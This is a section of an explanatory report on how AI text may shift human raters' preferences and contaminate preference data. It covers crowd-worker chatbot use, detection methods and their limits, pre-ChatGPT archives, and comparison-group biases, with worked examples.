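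The picture-guessing game by Yakura's group gives a rough figure for *a*. Players were 35 percentage points more likely to use a word if the chatbot had always used it than if the chatbot had always used its synonym, which makes *a* about 0.35. But this is a short-term effect on speech, not on ratings. Wei and colleagues set their equivalent of *a* to 0.01 for their simulations and did not estimate it from people. The two values also cover different lengths of time, so they can't be compared directly.

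The pull back, k, may be the hardest to estimate. Students' ideas still resembled each other a month after they stopped using ChatGPT, which suggests that the pull back can be slow, but that was a small study of ideas, not ratings. Retesting raters twice after their exposure ends, as the experiment with lists would, could give an estimate. If a 6-point effect had shrunk to 3 points by the second test, k would be 0.5 for the time between the two tests. The value matters a great deal because, with a = 0.35 and b = 0.5, the ideal eventually moves by 1.75 headings if k is 0.1 per generation, but by only 0.44 if k is 0.4.

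Finally, h* may move, since tastes in writing were changing long before AI. Carroll and colleagues handle this by estimating how preferences would have developed if users had received random recommendations. The equivalent for raters might be a group that reads an ordinary mix of human writing. Even then, a departure from h* is not necessarily a loss. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that we should ask, among other things, whether people endorse a change in their preferences on reflection. If raters spent months reading good prose without headings and still wanted three per page, they might have discovered that headings help.

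## Keeping human judgements and reference data free of AI influence

To find out whether raters' standards have changed, a developer needs some judgements that AI hasn't influenced. These are becoming harder to collect. A rater may submit a chatbot's answer as her own, so the "human" rating is a model's. Even if she does the work herself, years of reading AI text may have changed what she likes. The developer may be able to stop raters from using chatbots, but it can't undo a change in their taste.

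### How often AI does the rater's work

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that AI had helped to write 33% to 46% of 46 summaries of medical abstracts. The summaries were written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, where researchers recruit paid participants, and found that AI had helped to write about a third of the summaries.

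Summarising is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, so these figures are probably far above the average for online research. The best current estimate comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over the period. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of those submissions included AI help with an opinion, preference or other personal judgement.

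The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

A simple calculation shows when AI-made ratings matter. Suppose 52% of human raters prefer a bulleted answer to a plain one, while a chatbot picks the bullets 90% of the time. If a share p of the ratings comes from the chatbot, the share of choices for bullets is

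0.52(1 − p) + 0.90p

At p = 0.01 this is 52.4%, which hardly matters. At p = 0.3 it is 63%, and the score gap that a reward model learns grows from 0.08 to 0.55. Small panels are at more risk than the 1% average suggests. About 40 contractors produced InstructGPT's ratings, so one contractor who used a chatbot for all of their work would have supplied about 2.5% of the ratings.

Suspected AI use can also vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two sites in the summer of 2025. They suspected that 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk had used AI.

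Nobody has published a comparable figure for the people who rate answers for AI companies. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. In part of that work, described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), contractors read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of possible replies. A chatbot could easily do all of this, and Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in longer and better-paid tasks, so 1% may be too low for such jobs. But the risk of being caught and dismissed may discourage these contractors from using AI. On Prolific, researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 from studies known to have prohibited AI.

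AI agents can also complete surveys without human help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. But agents seem to be rare in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as possible AI, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk.

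Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and doesn't let outsiders test its detector. The detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the responses it flagged in the main study were of poor quality, whereas AI agents did better than people on the same survey. Gordon concludes that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. If he is right, the detector found hardly any modern agents, either because there were few or because the good ones went undetected.

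Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it is much harder for an agent to keep an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behaviour than to pass one survey. Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. The argument seems right for fake accounts, but these checks offer less protection against a real person with a long record who lets an agent do the work.

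### How detection works and where it fails

Many researchers rely on how an answer reads to judge whether AI wrote it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-made answers, most often because of an AI-like style or an unusually fast finish. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.) Speed may be a poor clue, though. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

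Software can check the text instead. In 2023, the commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West trained their own detector on summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people before ChatGPT's release and others by ChatGPT. It was 99% accurate in tests, but had the advantage of handling only one fixed task. Survey answers are often too short to give a detector much evidence.

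Xu and Malkin had more success detecting AI use from participants' behaviour. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. One participant had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on the chatbot's website, and deleted them before submitting. This method can wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program, and it misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. When workers in the Prolific follow-up were asked directly, only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

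A rating leaves much less evidence of AI use than written text does, because the rater only clicks. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers doesn't check. A company could count how often a rater switches away from the page, but Xu and Malkin found this unreliable. Judging from their accuracy figures, a rule based on frequent switching caught about 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 153 people.

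When AI use is rare, even a good detector can flag more human ratings than AI ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made ratings and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 ratings come from AI, it flags 90 of those and 99 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 3,000 of the ratings come from AI, it flags 2,700 of those and only 70 human ones.

False accusations also fall on some raters more than others. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman says that what looks like a bot is often a person abroad who speaks little English. If a company drops raters because their critiques sound like ChatGPT, it may lose some who picked up the style but wrote every word themselves. The remaining raters would then seem less influenced by AI than people in general are.

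Trying to prevent AI use can reduce it, but can also lower the quality of responses. Veselovsky and colleagues asked some Prolific workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract they were summarizing as an image, which they couldn't copy. This reduced estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. But workers who were directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even in summaries that the detector classed as human. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Checking workers across many tasks looks more promising. Without the 21 heaviest AI users in Sehgal and colleagues' sample, the share of AI-assisted submissions would have been 0.4%.

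*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fake survey answers in general. Removing them usually improves the data, but no single method reliably finds them.

### Archives from before ChatGPT

Researchers don't need a detector to check for chatbot use in text and ratings from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The two crowd-work studies relied on summaries from before that date, because only those showed what people wrote for the task without ChatGPT. Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays from 2021 for the same purpose, comparing them with AI revisions.

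Archives of ratings are smaller than archives of text, and even old ratings are not always free of AI influence. InstructGPT's contractors worked before ChatGPT's release, but they were among the first people paid to read model answers all day. Judgements of human writing make a better baseline. For example, old ICLR peer reviews could show how often reviewers complained about clarity before chatbots could write reviews for them.

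An archive also becomes less useful as it ages. Some of its health advice will be out of date, and a rater who marks it down in 2026 may do so because they know more. The archive contains no judgements of the work that people now give to AI agents, such as a day's worth of programming. A developer could train a reward model on ratings from 2021 and use it to score new answers, but its scores would be unreliable for features that were rare in 2021. Models may also have trained on published archives, so a rater who consults a chatbot could get an old human answer from the archive.

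Researchers also cannot simply add text from the web to the archive. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing in one in ten of the pages they sampled in July 2026.

### New human answers with proof of origin

For current questions, a company has to pay people to write new reference answers and check that they wrote the answers themselves. The cheapest way to check is to record keystrokes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flags pasted text and answers with too few keystrokes for their length. If a 600-character answer took 40 keystrokes, the participant can't have typed it. The researchers used the tool in three Prolific studies with 928 people and, after checking the flagged answers by hand, concluded that about 9% had used AI or some other outside source. In simulations, undetected cheating at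 this level shrank the effects researchers were looking for by 10% and increased the number of participants they needed by up to 30%.

A normal keystroke record is weaker evidence of unaided writing than an abnormal one is of AI use. Westwood's AI agent typed one letter at a time and added plausible typos and corrections. A person can also read an answer off her phone and type it in, so that the keystrokes look normal even though she didn't write the answer. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, but a recording wouldn't show the phone either.

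Supervised writing in a room without phones is much stronger evidence. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, 1,000 answers that take half an hour each would cost $7,500 in wages, and one supervisor for every ten writers would add 50 hours of work. Doctors or programmers would cost far more. The bigger drawback may be that the writers are less varied, because only people who live nearby can take part. Gordon makes a similar point about replacing online surveys with in-person interviews.

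Supervision can show that a person wrote an answer without help, but not that their writing is free of AI influence. In the picture-guessing experiment by Yakura's group, players kept using the chatbot's words after the chatbot was gone. Supervised answers from 2026 are therefore good evidence of how people write now, but they can't replace text from 2021 as a baseline.

Human answers aren't necessarily better. In the Prolific follow-up, summaries that the detector classed as AI-made kept 40% of the key terms, while those it classed as human kept 31%. A company that uses human answers as the standard for grading should check their quality as well as their origin.

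### Why AI-naive raters are a poor comparison group

If raters judge before seeing an AI suggestion, it can't affect their verdict, but their earlier exposure to AI still can. Raters with no exposure to AI would avoid both problems, but a company may not be able to find any. Of the 2,500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed without screening for AI use, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the rest must include occasional users and people who prefer another chatbot. Even someone who has never opened a chatbot has probably read AI text in search results, emails or news articles.

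People who avoid AI also differ from those who use it. Veselovsky and colleagues found that younger workers were more likely to use AI for the summaries. AI-naive raters may also have had less schooling or do less of their reading on a screen, and any of these differences could affect their taste.

Suppose 65% of people under 40 prefer bulleted answers, compared with 45% of people over 60, perhaps because the younger group reads on their phones. Suppose also that AI has not affected anyone's taste. A company recruits two pools of raters from these age groups.

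| | AI-naive pool | AI-using pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters under 40 | 20% | 80% |
| Preference for bullets, under 40 | 65% | 65% |
| Preference for bullets, over 60 | 45% | 45% |
| Preference for bullets, whole pool | 49% | 61% |

The AI-using pool likes bullets more by 12 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from age, not chatbot use, and it disappears when the company compares people of the same age.

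The company could correct for this by giving the younger AI-naive raters more weight, but it has few of them. In an AI-naive pool of 200, each of the 40 younger raters would have to count four times and each of the 160 older ones a quarter of a time. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

(40 × 4 + 160 × 0.25)² / (40 × 4² + 160 × 0.25²) = 40,000 / 650 ≈ 62

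After weighting, 200 raters give about as precise an answer as 62 would have given in a pool with the right mix of ages.

Weighting can't remove differences that nobody recorded. A 25-year-old who has never used a chatbot in 2026 may have avoided them because she dislikes their prose. If only 55% of the younger AI-naive raters prefer bullets for this reason, the weighted figure is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%. An 8-point gap remains even though AI hasn't changed anyone's taste.

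### Recording how much AI text each rater has seen

A company could record each rater's exposure to AI output and compare raters with more and less exposure, instead of looking for people with none. It already knows how many AI answers each rater has judged and which models wrote them. To measure chatbot use outside work, it could ask raters for estimates or, with their permission, count the conversations in their chatbot histories.

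Sehgal and colleagues' study suggests that this is feasible but leaves gaps. The researchers asked 767 people who had already shared their ChatGPT histories for another study to share their Prolific records too, and 425 agreed. ChatGPT histories don't cover other chatbots or AI text that people read elsewhere.

Errors in the record make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is. If the errors are random, the estimated effect of each extra hour is

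estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of raters' real exposure and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose ten more hours of AI text a week really raise a rater's preference for bullets by 4 points. If the errors vary as much as the real exposure does, the company will find only 2 points.

Causation can also run the other way, since people who already like bullets may use chatbots more. Following each rater over time helps because the company can check whether her choices change after her exposure to AI output rises. Assigning exposure at random, as in the experiment with lists and paragraphs, would rule out reverse causation. Neither method can detect a change that was complete before the records began.

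### Sealed sets of old items

A company can also seal a set of items now and use it to measure later changes. It might store 400 pairs of answers with the raters' choices, the exact instructions and a record of how it recruited the raters. Each year, it would open 50 pairs and have new raters, recruited in the same way, judge them under the original conditions. This would show whether the kind of person the company hires has changed, which repeated control items don't show because they retest the same people.

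The items need to stay secret so that models can't train on them and raters can't look up earlier verdicts. The company can check for leaks by opening a fresh batch each year and also reusing an old one. A shift that appears only in the reused batch would suggest that its items had leaked to some raters or their chatbots.

Using new raters makes the comparison less precise, because people differ in taste. Suppose raters' underlying preferences for bullets have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 300 raters judge 20 pairs each year, with different raters each time. The margin of error for the change between the years is then about 3.7 points, which is small enough to detect a large shift in taste but not a small one.

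The main drawback is that a set sealed in 2026 can't show what raters preferred in 2021. A company that kept pairs, choices and instructions from before ChatGPT could have those pairs rated again instead.

### Whether untouched ratings are the right ones

It is debatable whether judgements free of AI influence are worth having. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If its answers have led them to expect headings, a company that trained its chatbot only on the preferences of people who avoid chatbots would be designing it for people who don't use it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when researchers should stop treating AI's influence as contamination and accept it as part of how people now respond. Veselovsky and colleagues similarly ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic.

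This is a good argument for training on current users' preferences, since a reader who has come to like headings really does prefer them. It doesn't justify accepting ratings that a chatbot made, because a rater who pastes in a model's choice hasn't expressed a preference. A company that trains on what people want today can still use older ratings, from an archive or a sealed set, to see how far preferences have moved. If the preference for bullets has risen from 52% to 61%, the company can test whether bullets actually help, for instance by measuring how quickly readers find the advice about caffeine.

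Written instructions alone won't keep raters' standards from shifting. According to Cox, a guide for OpenAI's contractors describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Each rater still has to decide what sounds natural, and someone who reads chatbot answers all day may come to think that chatbot prose sounds natural. A company could attach examples that people rated before ChatGPT, to give raters a fixed point of comparison for new answers.
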